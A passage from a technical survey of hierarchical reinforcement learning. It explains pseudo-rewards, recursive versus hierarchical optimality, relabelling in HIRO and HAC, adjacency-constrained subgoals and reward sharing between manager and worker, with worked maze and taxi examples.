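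Badly chosen pseudo-rewards can cause unlimited losses. In the 2000 article, Dietterich puts a penalty of $L$ on the cell in front of the upper door, which makes the lower door the better exit, but the programmer has given the lower door a pseudo-reward of $-10L$. If $L$ is 1,000, the robot in the table accepts a real loss of about 1,000 to avoid a pseudo-penalty of 10,000, although leaving by the lower door would have reduced the task's reward by only 8. The real loss grows with $L$.

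### Keeping pseudo-reward out of the parent's estimates

Even correct pseudo-rewards lead to errors if the agent adds them to its ordinary value estimates. In the two-door maze, leaving through the upper door earns −4 in task reward during Exit and an expected −2 afterwards, for a correct total of −6. If Exit's value also includes its pseudo-reward of −2, that value becomes −6 and the total at Root becomes −8, because the last two moves are counted twice. The agent would then wrongly prefer another subtask worth −7 in total.

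Fixed penalties distort the parent's estimates even more. A child that ends in failure looks 100 points worse than it is, although the parent's completion function already includes the real consequences of failing. Dietterich writes that the pseudo-rewards "contaminate" the completion functions throughout the hierarchy, so the agent optimises a different task.

His algorithm, MAXQ-Q, prevents this by learning two completion functions for each subtask. The first, $\tilde C$, includes the pseudo-reward and serves only to choose actions inside the subtask. The second, $C$, leaves it out and supplies the values that parents use. After child $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ in $N$ steps, MAXQ-Q finds the best next action according to $\tilde C$:

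$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'}\left[\tilde C(i,s',a') + V(a',s')\right]$$

It then moves both functions towards new targets:

$$\tilde C(i,s,a) \;\to\; \gamma^{N}\left[\tilde R_i(s') + \tilde C(i,s',a^{*}) + V(a^{*},s')\right]$$

$$C(i,s,a) \;\to\; \gamma^{N}\left[C(i,s',a^{*}) + V(a^{*},s')\right]$$

The pseudo-reward $\tilde R_i$ appears only in the first target. The second target uses the same action $a^{*}$, even if another action would earn more task reward, because the parent's choices must be based on what the child's actual policy will earn. In the example, Exit uses a value of −6 to choose the upper door and passes −4 to Root.

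Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1 if, among other conditions, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and exploration keeps trying every action while becoming greedy in the limit. The proof starts with single actions and works up the hierarchy. Once the policies of a subtask's children have settled, the children's durations and end states have stable probabilities, so learning the subtask is an ordinary learning problem.

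The agent also has to break ties in a fixed order. Suppose a cell is equally far from both doors and both have a pseudo-reward of 0. Either door is optimal for Exit, but Root's remaining return is −2 after one and −6 after the other. If Exit kept switching between them, Root's problem would keep changing.

### Computing or passing down the end values

*Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Cao and Ray, 2012) defines the ideal pseudo-reward for an end state as the reward that an agent following a hierarchically optimal policy would expect from that state until the whole task ends. This definition is circular for a designer, because the purpose of training is to find such a policy. The available methods avoid this circularity in different ways.

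Dean and Lin proposed an iterative method in 1995. It starts with guesses for the values of the end states, solves all the subtasks, computes the value of each end state under the resulting policy and uses these values as the next guesses. In the two-door maze, one round is enough. The robot's policy in the second room is already correct, so the computed values, −2 and −6, are correct too, and solving Exit again with them gives the right policy. In general the method takes more rounds, because the value of one subtask's end states can depend on the policies of other subtasks. Dean and Lin proved that the method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich notes that solving the hierarchy repeatedly is not always faster than solving the flat problem.

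Parr instead prepares several policies for each subtask, each suited to different end values. With enough policies, the hierarchy can approximate the hierarchically optimal policy as closely as desired. But the method requires solving a series of linear programs that grow with the number of states, and Dietterich considers it quite inefficient. He suggests a version that needs less computation, in which the programmer defines a few copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and the parent learns which copy to call.

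Andre and Russell's language ALisp, in which a programmer writes part of the agent's program and leaves some choices to learning, adds a third term to the value:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

The first two terms match MAXQ's $V$ and $C$, and $Q_e$ is the reward the agent expects after the current subtask ends. An agent that maximises the whole sum can learn a hierarchically optimal policy. But $Q_e$ covers the whole remaining future, so it may depend on almost every feature of the world. A taxi choosing its next turn would need a value that depends on all the passengers it might serve later.

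Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) avoid learning this term directly in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*. Their agent learns the probability $P_e(e \mid s,a)$ that the subtask will end in state $e$, and combines it with the parent's value for that state:

$$Q_e(s,a) = \sum_{e} P_e(e \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{parent}}(e)$$

When a parent calls a child, the parent passes down its values for the possible end states. In the two-door maze, a route that leads to the upper door 90% of the time and the lower door 10% of the time would have $Q_e = 0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-6) = -2.4$.

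One test of the method used a taxi that serves a series of passengers, some more generous than others. After each drop-off the taxi stays where it is, so accepting a passenger also determines where the next job begins. A recursively optimal agent was slightly too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. The agent with end values learned a better policy, and did so slightly faster than an agent that learned $Q_e$ directly.

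The end-state probabilities can be just as complicated as the values they replace. Marthi and colleagues simplify them by keeping only features that are relevant to the parent and that the child can affect. In one version of the task, traffic affects the tolls but changes only once per passenger, whichever passenger the taxi picks. The agent can therefore ignore future tolls when choosing a passenger. It learned as quickly with this simplification as it did in the version without traffic, but had difficulty learning to choose passengers reliably when the simplification was removed.

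If traffic changes at every step, a longer trip affects the tolls that follow, and the agent also has to predict how long each trip will take. Marthi and colleagues found a more complicated version that their exact method can't represent compactly. The programmer must also specify which features each subtask may ignore, and they tested the method only on variants of the taxi task.

### Paying for a better end state

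Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes proposed a simpler exchange between parent and child in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (2008). The parent pays the child a subsidy for each end state, equal to that state's value to the parent minus the value of the worst end state:

$$\text{subsidy}(e) = V_{\text{parent}}(e) - \min_{e'} V_{\text{parent}}(e')$$

In the two-door maze, this value is 4 for the upper door and 0 for the lower one. From the cell in the table, Exit then receives −4 + 4 = 0 through the upper door and −2 + 0 = −2 through the lower one, so it correctly chooses the upper door.

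The subsidy doesn't distort the parent's estimate, because the parent subtracts it from the expected return that the child passes up. Here that return is 0, and subtracting the subsidy of 4 leaves −4, the task reward that Exit receives.

Schultink and colleagues tested this on a two-room task. Each move uses one unit of fuel, moving with an empty tank incurs an extra penalty of 10, and the vehicle can refuel only in the first room. The recursively optimal policy leaves by the nearer door without refuelling and earns a total reward of −50. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels, leaves by the other door and earns 3. The agent with subsidies and a flat Q-learner both found the better policy, while MAXQ learned the worse one.

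The subsidies never reached their correct values, but they came close enough to change the child's choice. A subsidy can do this only if the child observes what makes one end state better than another. An Exit subtask whose state omits the fuel level to save memory can't learn to refuel, however large the parent's subsidy for ending with a full tank.

On a larger taxi task with fuel, Schultink and colleagues' method was slower than MAXQ and not clearly better in the end. They came to think that the recursively and hierarchically optimal policies barely differ on that task. They do not prove that their method reaches hierarchical optimality in general.

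### Learning the end values by sampling

Cao and Ray explain why it is risky for an agent to learn its pseudo-rewards like any other values, by moving each one a little towards the reward that follows. A pseudo-reward is an estimate, but it is also part of the child's learning problem, so each change gives the child a different problem to solve. The child's new policy then produces different experience for the next estimate.

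The method keeps a probability distribution over each unknown pseudo-reward. When a parent finishes, the method takes each child the parent ran and adds the discounted reward received after that child ended to the current estimate of the parent's own pseudo-reward. This sum is an observation that updates the distribution, and the agent draws its next pseudo-reward from the updated distribution. Early on, the draws vary widely, so the agent tries different preferences among the end states. The method uses only recent observations, because the early ones come from poor policies.

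Cao and Ray tested the method on a taxi task and on a maze of hallways with 4,320 states. They modified the taxi task to let the taxi drop the passenger at any marked square, so Navigate needed a pseudo-reward to favour the right one. On both tasks, agents with all pseudo-rewards set to zero did worst among those with fixed or sampled values. The sampling method learned policies as good as those with hand-set pseudo-rewards. Updating the estimates in the ordinary way reached roughly the recursively optimal result on the taxi task but failed to converge in the hallways.

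ALisp's three-part values also led to hierarchically optimal policies on both tasks, but more slowly, especially in the hallways. Cao and Ray suggest that this method does more work than necessary, because the agent only needs values that rank the best end state first by a large enough margin, not an accurate value for every end state.

However, sampling takes a lot of computing time. On a standard taxi task with fixed pseudo-rewards, their Bayesian version of MAXQ took 205 seconds to run 500 episodes, compared with about 2 seconds for ordinary MAXQ. Much of that time goes into sampling models of the environment and practising in them, so the figure doesn't isolate the time needed to learn pseudo-rewards. They expect the method to reach hierarchical optimality but don't prove it.

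Whether these methods are worth using depends on how the designer has divided the task. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2007), in *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, extended both recursive and hierarchical optimality to tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. In their tests on two problems of scheduling automated vehicles, the recursively and hierarchically optimal policies differed in the smaller problem and were the same in the larger one. When the two policies are the same, better end values can't improve the final policy.

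### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Dietterich objected that Dayan and Hinton's feudal algorithm doesn't converge to any well-defined optimal policy. Later work provides guarantees for a more precisely defined form of feudal learning. *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) models a manager and a worker as two Markov decision processes. The manager's process depends on the worker's policy, so the manager's environment changes as the worker improves.

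They prove that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at both levels with probability 1. According to Carvalho's summary for AIhub (2024), the proof has two parts. The first shows that the manager's environment changes smoothly with the worker's policy, so it settles when the worker does. The second shows that Q-learning converges in a changing environment that eventually settles. Dietterich's argument similarly works from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards.

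*An ODE method approach for proving convergence and stability of Q-learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) gives conditions under which the two levels' updates converge and remain stable when they affect each other. A fuller treatment, *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proves that each level's value estimates stay finite and approach the optimal values for that level's decision process.

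In Carvalho and colleagues' setting, "correct" means correct for each level's own problem, so the guarantee is closer to recursive than to hierarchical optimality. In the two-door maze, a worker rewarded only for leaving the room quickly learns to use the nearer door. From the cell in the table, the manager converges to an accurate value of −8, even though the agent takes two more moves than necessary.

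In *Sample Complexity of Hierarchical Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Robert and colleagues (2023) derive a lower bound on the experience an agent needs when it divides a task by goals. The bound helps to predict how much faster a hierarchy might learn, but a hierarchy that needs little experience can still converge to a policy that ends a subtask at the wrong door.

### When a feudal agent needs no end values

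A feudal manager can avoid the two-door problem if its goal space lets it specify a particular door. It then learns that the upper door leads to a total of −6 and the lower one to −8, and chooses the upper. Dietterich points out that the gap between the two standards doesn't arise when each subtask has a single end state. Earlier researchers had mostly studied such subtasks, which he thinks is why nobody had noticed the problem.

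The whole state must be the same, not just the position, since a robot can arrive at the same door with a full or an empty tank. The worker's reward must also include any task reward the worker can gain or lose on the way, as a MAXQ subtask's reward does.

With discounting, the worker's speed also affects the value of everything that follows. Suppose there are two routes to the same end state, where the agent can expect a further reward of 10. One takes six steps and has a penalty of 1 on the first step, and the other takes ten steps and has no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth $-1 + 0.9^{6} \times 10$, or about 4.3, and the long one about 3.5. In a MAXQ subtask with an end value of 0, the penalty is the only difference between the routes, so the worker takes the long one. The subtask needs the correct end value to favor the short route, even though it can end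 in only one state.

In agents such as HIRO, the manager chooses a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, so a subtask can end in almost any state. The worker's distance to the subgoal then acts as the value of that end state. This value is too favourable when the worker is pressed against the wall beside a doorway and the subgoal is on the other side.

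## Training both levels while the worker is still learning

A manager can choose good subgoals only if it can predict what the worker will do with them. In most two-level agents, both levels learn at the same time, so the worker's response to a given subgoal keeps changing. This makes the manager's problem non-stationary, meaning the same subgoal in the same state has different results at different times.

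### One subgoal, recorded early and replayed late

Many agents store their experience in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from each record repeatedly. They therefore need less new experience, but some of the records come from an earlier version of the worker.

Suppose the robot is in the upper-left of the four rooms and the manager sets the lower hallway as the subgoal. The worker has had little training, so it wanders for ten steps and ends in a corner of the same room. The agent stores the starting cell, the subgoal, a task reward of zero and the corner. Much later, the worker reliably reaches that hallway in eight steps, but the old record is still in the buffer.

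Suppose the manager now values the corner at 0.1 and the hallway at 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9. The old record gives the subgoal a target of $0.9^{10} \times 0.1$, or about 0.03, while a new attempt gives $0.9^{8} \times 0.5$, or about 0.22. If nine in ten records of this subgoal are old, the manager's estimate settles near 0.05, and it may avoid a subgoal that now works. The manager can also overestimate a subgoal. If it once set a useless hallway as the subgoal and the untrained worker happened to pass through a useful one, the record raises the value of the useless subgoal.

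The worker's records stay useful for longer than the manager's, because where a move takes the robot depends on the floor and not on the subgoal, and the agent can recompute the pseudo-reward for any subgoal. But the mix of subgoals the worker receives changes as the manager learns, so *S3* describes simultaneous training as a source of non-stationarity for both levels.

One option is to discard old experience and learn only from what the current worker does, but this takes far more experience. Another is to train the worker first and then freeze it. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HIRO. They trained the worker on random goals for 2 million steps, then froze it and trained the manager. The frozen worker did better than ordinary HIRO on AntGather, where a simulated ant collects apples and avoids bombs, using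 much the same movements throughout. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to keep learning as the ant reached new parts of the environment.

When a worker failed to reach its subgoal, Dayan and Hinton skipped the manager's update. The methods below keep the experience but change the goal stored with it, which is called relabelling.

### Turning the worker's failures into practice

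A worker with a sparse reward learns nothing from an attempt that misses its subgoal. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for flat agents, makes it possible to learn from these attempts. In the example above, the robot was sent to the hallway and ended in the corner. The agent stores the same moves again with the corner as the goal, so the last move has a reward of 1. The worker learns something about reaching corners, which may also help it reach other places.

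The agent has to decide which goals to substitute. In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) list three options: states from later in the same attempt, from anywhere in the same attempt, or from anywhere in the buffer. They use the first. On a small grid, the agent can substitute every possible goal after each move.

This relabelling reduces one of the misalignments from the four rooms, the worker's failure to reach its subgoal. It doesn't update the manager's outdated records or improve a bad subgoal. It also can't correct a harmful route, because the relabelled record marks the trip to the corner as a success even if the robot crossed wet cells on the way. Zhou and colleagues point out that hindsight also can't teach a worker to complete a subtask in an area it has never explored.

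Hindsight relabelling has had mixed results in two-level agents. When Nachum and colleagues relabelled the worker's experience in HIRO with randomly chosen goals, learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. They suggest that the worker had to learn to reach almost any conceivable goal instead of just the ones its manager set. Dayan and Hinton saw the same wasted learning in their maze. HIRO's worker also has less to gain from hindsight than a worker with a sparse reward, because its reward already depends on its distance from the goal.

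### HIRO's correction for the manager

HIRO relabels the manager's experience. Its manager outputs a goal $g_t$, the desired change in the ant's position and posture, so the target is the current state plus $g_t$. At each later step, the agent updates the goal to $g_{i+1} = s_i + g_i - s_{i+1}$, which keeps the target fixed as the ant moves. After $c$ steps, the manager chooses a new goal.

When the manager learns from an old record, HIRO looks for the subgoal that would make today's worker behave as the old worker did. If $a_i$ are the recorded actions and $\mu(s_i, g_i)$ is the action today's worker would choose, the new subgoal is the one with the highest score:

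$$\tilde g_t = \arg\max_{g_t}\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, g_i)\rVert^{2}\right]$$

This score is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the log-probability of the old actions under the current worker, whose actions include some random noise during training.

Suppose a robot on a line starts at 0, and the manager asks for a move of +3. The untrained worker goes the wrong way, taking three actions of −1 and ending at −3. Today's worker takes one step towards its target each time and stands still once it is there. The scores for three possible subgoals are:

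- **+3, the original request.** Today's worker would choose +1 every time, which differs from the old action by 2 at each step. The score is −½(4 + 4 + 4) = −6.
- **−1.** It would choose −1, then 0, then +1 from the states the robot visited. The score is −½(0 + 1 + 4) = −2.5.
- **−3.** It would choose −1 each time, exactly as recorded, so the score is 0.

HIRO stores −3 as the subgoal in place of the original +3, so the manager learns that a subgoal of −3 leads to an outcome of −3. With the original record, it would have learned that a subgoal of +3 leads to that outcome.

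Searching all possible subgoals would take too long, so HIRO scores only ten candidates. One is the original subgoal, which is often still right if the worker has hardly changed. Another is the change in state the robot actually achieved, $s_{t+c} - s_t$. HIRO samples the other eight from a distribution centred on that change.

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO for 10 million steps on four tasks and averaged the results of the best policy from each of ten runs. HIRO succeeded 99% of the time on AntMaze, 92% on AntPush and 66% on AntFall, in which the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. It scored 3.02 on AntGather, where the ant gains a point for each apple and loses one for each bomb. The best competing method scored 1.92 on AntGather. On the other three tasks, one version of FeUdal Networks reached 56% on AntPush, but no other competing result exceeded 16%. The comparison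 with FeUdal Networks is less certain because the official code wasn't available and the team wrote their own implementation.

These scores are for the whole agent. HIRO could still do quite well when the team removed the relabelling and trained the manager on its unaltered records. Relabelling helped a lot on AntPush and AntFall, the two tasks with a block to move. The frozen worker's better result on AntGather suggests that relabelling is imperfect, as the team acknowledges.

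HIRO's rule addresses bad subgoals that the manager chooses because its records come from an older worker. It doesn't help the worker reach subgoals or stop the manager from choosing impossible ones. The relabelled record also keeps the old trip's states and task reward. Suppose the old worker crossed two wet cells on its way to a hallway, and a better-trained worker now goes around them. There may be no subgoal that would make the new worker repeat the old trip, so HIRO picks the closest match, and the manager still learns that this subgoal loses two points.

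### Hindsight actions and subgoal tests

Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, use a simpler substitution. If the manager sets one state as the subgoal and the worker ends in another, they rewrite the record as if the subgoal had been the state the worker reached. They call this action replay, and later papers call the substituted subgoals hindsight actions. Their paper presents HierQ, a version for small grids, and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which uses neural networks.

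In HierQ, a manager that starts in $s$ and finds the robot in $s'$ when the subtask ends makes this update, where $G$ is the goal of the whole task:

$$Q(s,s',G) \leftarrow Q(s,s',G) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{g} Q(s',g,G) - Q(s,s',G)\right]$$

The state $s'$ that the worker reached replaces the requested subgoal in the record. In the four rooms, the old record becomes a request for the corner that led to the corner. This record stays accurate for any later worker that can reach the corner. The worker learns by ordinary hindsight replay, with one update for every possible goal after each move.

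Levy and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of replay with five squares in a row. The agent starts in square 1 and has to reach square 5, and the worker gets two moves for each subgoal. For brevity, the worker always happens to move right, and the manager sets square 5 as the subgoal until it finds a better one.

1. In the first episode, the robot moves through all five squares. The worker learns each single move, including 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, because hindsight treats each square it enters as a goal.
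2. The manager's request for square 5 fails after two moves, with the robot in square 3. After two more moves the robot is in square 5, so the manager learns to ask for square 5 from square 3.
3. In the second episode, the worker combines single moves into pairs. After the first move it knows how to get from 1 to 3, and after the third, from 3 to 5.
4. After the second move of that episode, the manager learns to ask for square 3 from square 1, because it already knows that square 3 leads to the goal.

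Both levels have now learned the whole route, even though the worker failed its first request. If the manager's training had been delayed until the worker was competent, the manager would have learned nothing from that failure.

Hindsight actions train the manager as if its worker were perfect. This does little harm in HierQ, because the table of values starts low and a subgoal that the robot never reaches never gets an update, so its value stays low. But a neural network also estimates values for subgoals it has no records of, and it may give an impossible one a high value. If the manager keeps choosing that subgoal, hindsight rewrites each failure as a request for a different subgoal, so the high value never comes down.

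HAC therefore tests some of its subgoals. In a fixed share of attempts, all levels act without the random noise they normally use to explore. If the worker misses the subgoal the manager set, the agent stores that subgoal with a penalty. Levy and colleagues write that these tests made a significant difference to their results. They acknowledge that the manager can receive contradictory information. It may learn in hindsight that a doorway is a useful subgoal, and later receive a penalty for setting the same subgoal because the worker missed it. They expect such conflicts to average out and to fade as the worker improves.

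Together, hindsight actions and tests deal with outdated records and with requests that the worker can't carry out, but they don't remove the effects of luck. If a slip takes the robot through a doorway, the rewritten record lists the far side as the manager's subgoal and marks it as reached, even though the worker might fail to get there nine times out of ten. Tests correct this only when they cover the same subgoal. They also can't detect a harmful route, because they check only whether the robot arrived.

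In principle, HIRO's rule handles an imperfect worker better than HAC's hindsight actions do. If the current worker always stops one step short, HIRO can relabel a three-step trip as a request for four steps, while a hindsight action always relabels it as a request for three. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two on a U-shaped ant maze. Both learned faster than an agent without relabelling, and HIRO's rule did better than HAC's. The comparison covers only one maze and five runs. The paper's own variant of HIRO's rule had a slight further advantage, but its final performance depended on a setting that limits how far the new subgoal may move from the old one.

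### Keeping subgoals within reach

Relabelling changes the recorded subgoal after the worker has missed it. It would be better for the manager to avoid setting unreachable subgoals, since a worker with ten steps gets little useful practice from a target fifty steps away. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) limits the manager to subgoals that the worker could reach in the $k$ steps before the manager chooses again.

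Distance here is the smallest expected number of steps from one state to another under any policy. By this measure, cells on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart. A subgoal is adjacent if its distance from the current state is at most $k$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the manager needn't lose anything by this. Suppose a target is 25 steps away and $k = 10$. The shortest route to it passes through some state after ten steps, and those ten steps are also a shortest route to that state, since a shortcut would shorten the whole trip. A worker that always takes shortest routes therefore makes the same first ten moves whether the manager's subgoal is the distant target or the state on the way. The proof assumes that moves have no random effects, that the agent can get from every state to every other state, and that the worker is already optimal, which is false while it is still learning.

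In practice the manager pays a penalty for distance beyond the limit:

$$\eta\,\max\left(\frac{d}{k} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the subgoal and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A subgoal 10 steps away incurs no penalty, while one 25 steps away incurs a penalty of $1.5\eta$.

The agent has to learn these distances, and computing them exactly would be about as hard as training a perfect worker. The constraint, however, depends only on whether the robot can get from one state to another in $k$ steps. The agent keeps a table of the states it has visited and marks a pair as adjacent when the robot has gone from one to the other within $k$ steps on a past trip. In *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), each newly visited state adds a row and a column to the table. A neural network then learns from the table to place adjacent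 states close together and other states farther apart, so the agent can estimate whether pairs it hasn't tried are adjacent. For the ant, the table uses squares of the floor instead of exact positions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method, HRAC, on two grid tasks and three ant tasks, with five runs each. It did about as well as HIRO in the grid maze and better on the other four tasks. It also outperformed a version that used a HAC-style penalty for non-adjacent subgoals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network, from which the manager can learn how to move a subgoal closer, whereas a penalty only lowers the manager's reward. Random shifts to the ant's position at every step violate the proof's assumption about random effects, but HRAC still outperformed HIRO under the largest shifts they tried.

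The table combines trips by many versions of the worker, so it shows what the robot can do in principle, but the current worker may still fail to reach an adjacent subgoal. A reachable subgoal can also be useless, as when the manager sends the robot back and forth between two nearby hallways.

### A limit that grows with the worker

HRAC's limit stays at $k$ steps throughout training, while MENTOR adjusts its limit to the worker's current ability. MENTOR regularly tests the worker on the manager's subgoals, raises the limit when the success rate passes a high threshold, and lowers it when the rate falls below a low one. Subgoals therefore start easy and get harder as the worker improves.

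MENTOR also learns its distances from experience. If two states are 10 steps apart in an attempt of 50 steps, the network learns a distance of 0.2. A subgoal that the worker failed to reach gets the maximum distance, 1. Without these examples, the network would learn only from trips the worker completed, and the manager could mistake a hard subgoal for an easy one.

The manager's reward in MENTOR comes from people's comparisons of subgoals, and people tend to prefer subgoals near the final goal, whether or not the worker can reach them. The limit counteracts this. In a task where the robot had to go through four rooms, a manager without the limit quickly moved its subgoals to the final goal, while a manager with the limit placed them room by room along the route. In two tasks with a robot arm, the worker also learned more slowly without the limit, because it received subgoals of random difficulty.

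Zhou and colleagues tried fixed penalty weights of 0.5, 5 and 20. The two smaller weights made learning slow, and the largest made it faster but unstable. They got better results by adjusting the weight automatically, raising it when subgoals exceeded the limit and lowering it when they didn't.

### Subgoals with predictable results

A worker may be able to reach a subgoal and still miss it half the time. *S3*, from July 2026, adds a measure of this uncertainty to HRAC. In its example, a manager chooses between a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but the outcome is much harder to predict at the doorway.

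S3 trains a network to predict where the robot will be $c$ steps after it receives a subgoal. The network predicts several possible positions, each with a probability and a spread. A single average position would be misleading, because a robot that either gets through a doorway or bounces off it never ends up halfway between those two outcomes.

S3 measures uncertainty as the total variance of where the robot ends up. Suppose the robot gets through the doorway half the time and otherwise ends up 4 metres away, with a variance of 0.25 around each place. Each place is 2 metres from the average, which adds $2^2 = 4$, so the total is 4.25. If the robot always reaches the junction with the same spread, the total is 0.25. S3 multiplies the variance by a small negative weight, uses the result as a potential, and adds the change in potential to the manager's reward.

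The table gives success rates in percent. The last three columns come from S3's tests, with 5 million training steps and five runs. For comparison, the first column gives HIRO's original scores, which come from 10 million steps and use the best policy from each run.

| Task | HIRO (original tests) | HIRO | HRAC | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntFall | 66 | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| AntPush | 92 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
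| AntMaze | 99 | 79 | 83 | 83 |

The only clear gain is on AntFall, where a badly placed block or a fall into the chasm can't be undone. On AntPush, HRAC's average of 18% has a standard error of 18 points. With five runs, the average and standard error can be equal only if one run had all the successes, which means it succeeded about 90% of the time. The small difference between HRAC and S3 on this task therefore means very little. HIRO's low scores may be due to the shorter training, and it is unclear whether S3 would keep its lead on AntFall with 10 million steps.

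It is also unclear how the added reward produces the gain. Potential-based shaping is meant to leave the manager's best policy unchanged, so S3's term should speed up learning without making the manager permanently more cautious. But S3's potential depends on the chosen subgoal and a changing network as well as the state, so Ng and colleagues' original theorem doesn't cover it. *S3* relies on later extensions of the theorem and keeps the term's weight small enough for the task reward to dominate.

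### The cost of caution

A manager can satisfy all these constraints by always choosing an adjacent cell as the subgoal. The worker then reaches every subgoal, and where it ends up each time is easy to predict, but the robot may never get near the task's goal.

Suppose the doorway is the only way to the goal, getting through it earns a task reward of 1, and the worker succeeds half the time. If the manager's reward includes a plain penalty of 0.2 times the variance, asking for the doorway is worth 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35. Asking for the junction earns no task reward and incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the manager prefers the junction. The worker then gets no practice at the doorway, so its results there stay unpredictable and the penalty never falls. With a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the doorway would be worth about 0.29 and the manager would choose it.

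S3's version of the penalty is less likely to cause this, because a difference in potential mostly cancels out at the next decision. HAC also has some protection. Its manager discounts once per subgoal, so a route with many closely spaced subgoals is worth less than one with a few distant ones. But this works only after the agent has reached the goal, because until then every route is worth nothing.

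Zhou and colleagues ran into a related problem. They warn that too heavy a penalty can make the agent miss the best solution, and they found that as the limit grew, the manager sometimes stuck to subgoals that suited the old limit and stopped trying the better ones that the new limit allowed. They added a bonus for varied choices, which worked better than a bonus for visiting new states.

A constraint that keeps subgoals within the worker's reach therefore needs to be balanced by something that encourages harder ones. The designer can raise the limit as the worker improves, reserve some attempts for subgoals beyond it, or gradually weaken the penalty.

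### How long a subgoal should stand

The interval between subgoals affects how quickly the manager's records become outdated. With a short interval, the state the worker reaches depends on only a few of its actions, and the manager can soon correct a mistake. But the manager has to make more decisions, and the worker has less time to do anything useful. With a long interval, small changes in the worker add up, so the same subgoal can lead to very different states at different stages of training.

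*S3* tested intervals of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps on AntMaze. The agent reached the goal fastest with an interval of 10, and 20 was comparable. At 5 steps the worker had too little time to use its skills, and at 50 or more learning became unstable. These results come from one maze and one agent, with the other settings held fixed, so a different interval might work better for a faster robot or a larger room.

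*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) studies the same choice in a latent reasoning model, a neural network that repeatedly updates its internal state before it answers. The model solves puzzles by inferring a rule from coloured grids. It has no environment to move through, so each of the worker's steps is an update to the worker's part of the internal state. A slower part of the network acts as the manager, setting a direction for these updates and keeping it for $P$ steps. A small extra term in the training loss rewards the worker for moving in that direction.

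Chadha tested $P$ values of 1 to 6 and 8. The loss measures errors in the model's answers, so lower is better. Without subgoals, the loss was 1.640. Setting a new subgoal at every step raised it to 1.674, while setting one every two steps left it almost unchanged at 1.638. The loss was lowest at three steps, 1.544, and stayed at or below 1.590 for the longer intervals tested. Changing the subgoal too often therefore raised the loss more than keeping it too long.

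The evidence for three steps in particular is weak. Over five runs with $P = 3$, the average loss was 1.595, which is higher than every single-run result from three to eight steps. With $P = 4$, the average was 1.601, and both averages had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs. The differences within this range could easily be due to chance, and even the gain over the model without subgoals is only about one standard deviation. All these losses were measured on the training puzzles. On a separate set of puzzles, subgoals reduced the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

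Chadha's intervals can't be carried over to a robot, because three updates to an internal state don't correspond to any particular number of steps across a floor. The more useful result is that a subgoal may need to last several steps to have any benefit. For an agent that acts in an environment, a designer could start with an interval of about 10 steps, as HIRO does, and compare it with 5 and 20. The comparison is worth repeating late in training, because a worker that needed 10 steps to reach a hallway early on may later need only six.

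## Deciding how much task reward the worker sees

Relabelling and reachable subgoals help a manager cope with an imperfect worker, but they leave the worker's reward as it was. A worker that receives only pseudo-reward still takes the wet route to the hallway. The designer can hide the task reward from the worker completely, as Dayan and Hinton proposed, or give it a weighted mixture:

$$r^{\text{worker}} = r^{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{pseudo}}$$

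A larger $\alpha$ makes obeying the manager more important. Another way to align the levels leaves the worker's reward unchanged. The manager receives a small share of the worker's pseudo-reward and learns, through the worker's network, which subgoals would increase that pseudo-reward.

### The case for hiding and the case for sharing

Hiding the task reward from the worker keeps its skills reusable. Suppose the goal of the task is in the lower-right room. A worker with only pseudo-reward learns to reach whichever hallway the manager sets as its subgoal, while one that also receives task reward may learn to head for the lower-right room regardless of the subgoal, and would have to unlearn this if the goal moved. Hiding the task reward also lets the worker learn from a manager that is still making mistakes, which was Dayan and Hinton's original argument.

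Sharing the task reward lets the worker avoid harm that the manager's subgoals can't express. On the wet floor, the six-step route earns a pseudo-return of 0.59 and the ten-step dry route earns 0.39. If the third and fourth cells on the short route are wet, the discounted penalty is about 1.54. A worker that sees this penalty prefers the dry route for any $\alpha$ below about 7.6, with no change to the manager or its goal space. A worker with a share of the task reward can also correct a bad subgoal, for example by stepping onto the task's goal when the manager has sent it to a hallway.

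But with the same freedom, the worker can also learn to ignore good subgoals. Suppose the robot only has time to reach a doorway, which is its subgoal and has a pseudo-reward of 1, or a coin worth 1 point of task reward. Ignoring discounting, the worker takes the coin if $\alpha$ is below 1 and goes to the doorway if it is above 1. Taking the coin is right if there is no reward beyond the doorway. But if the robot would collect 10 points there during the next subtask, it ends up with 9 fewer points by taking the coin.

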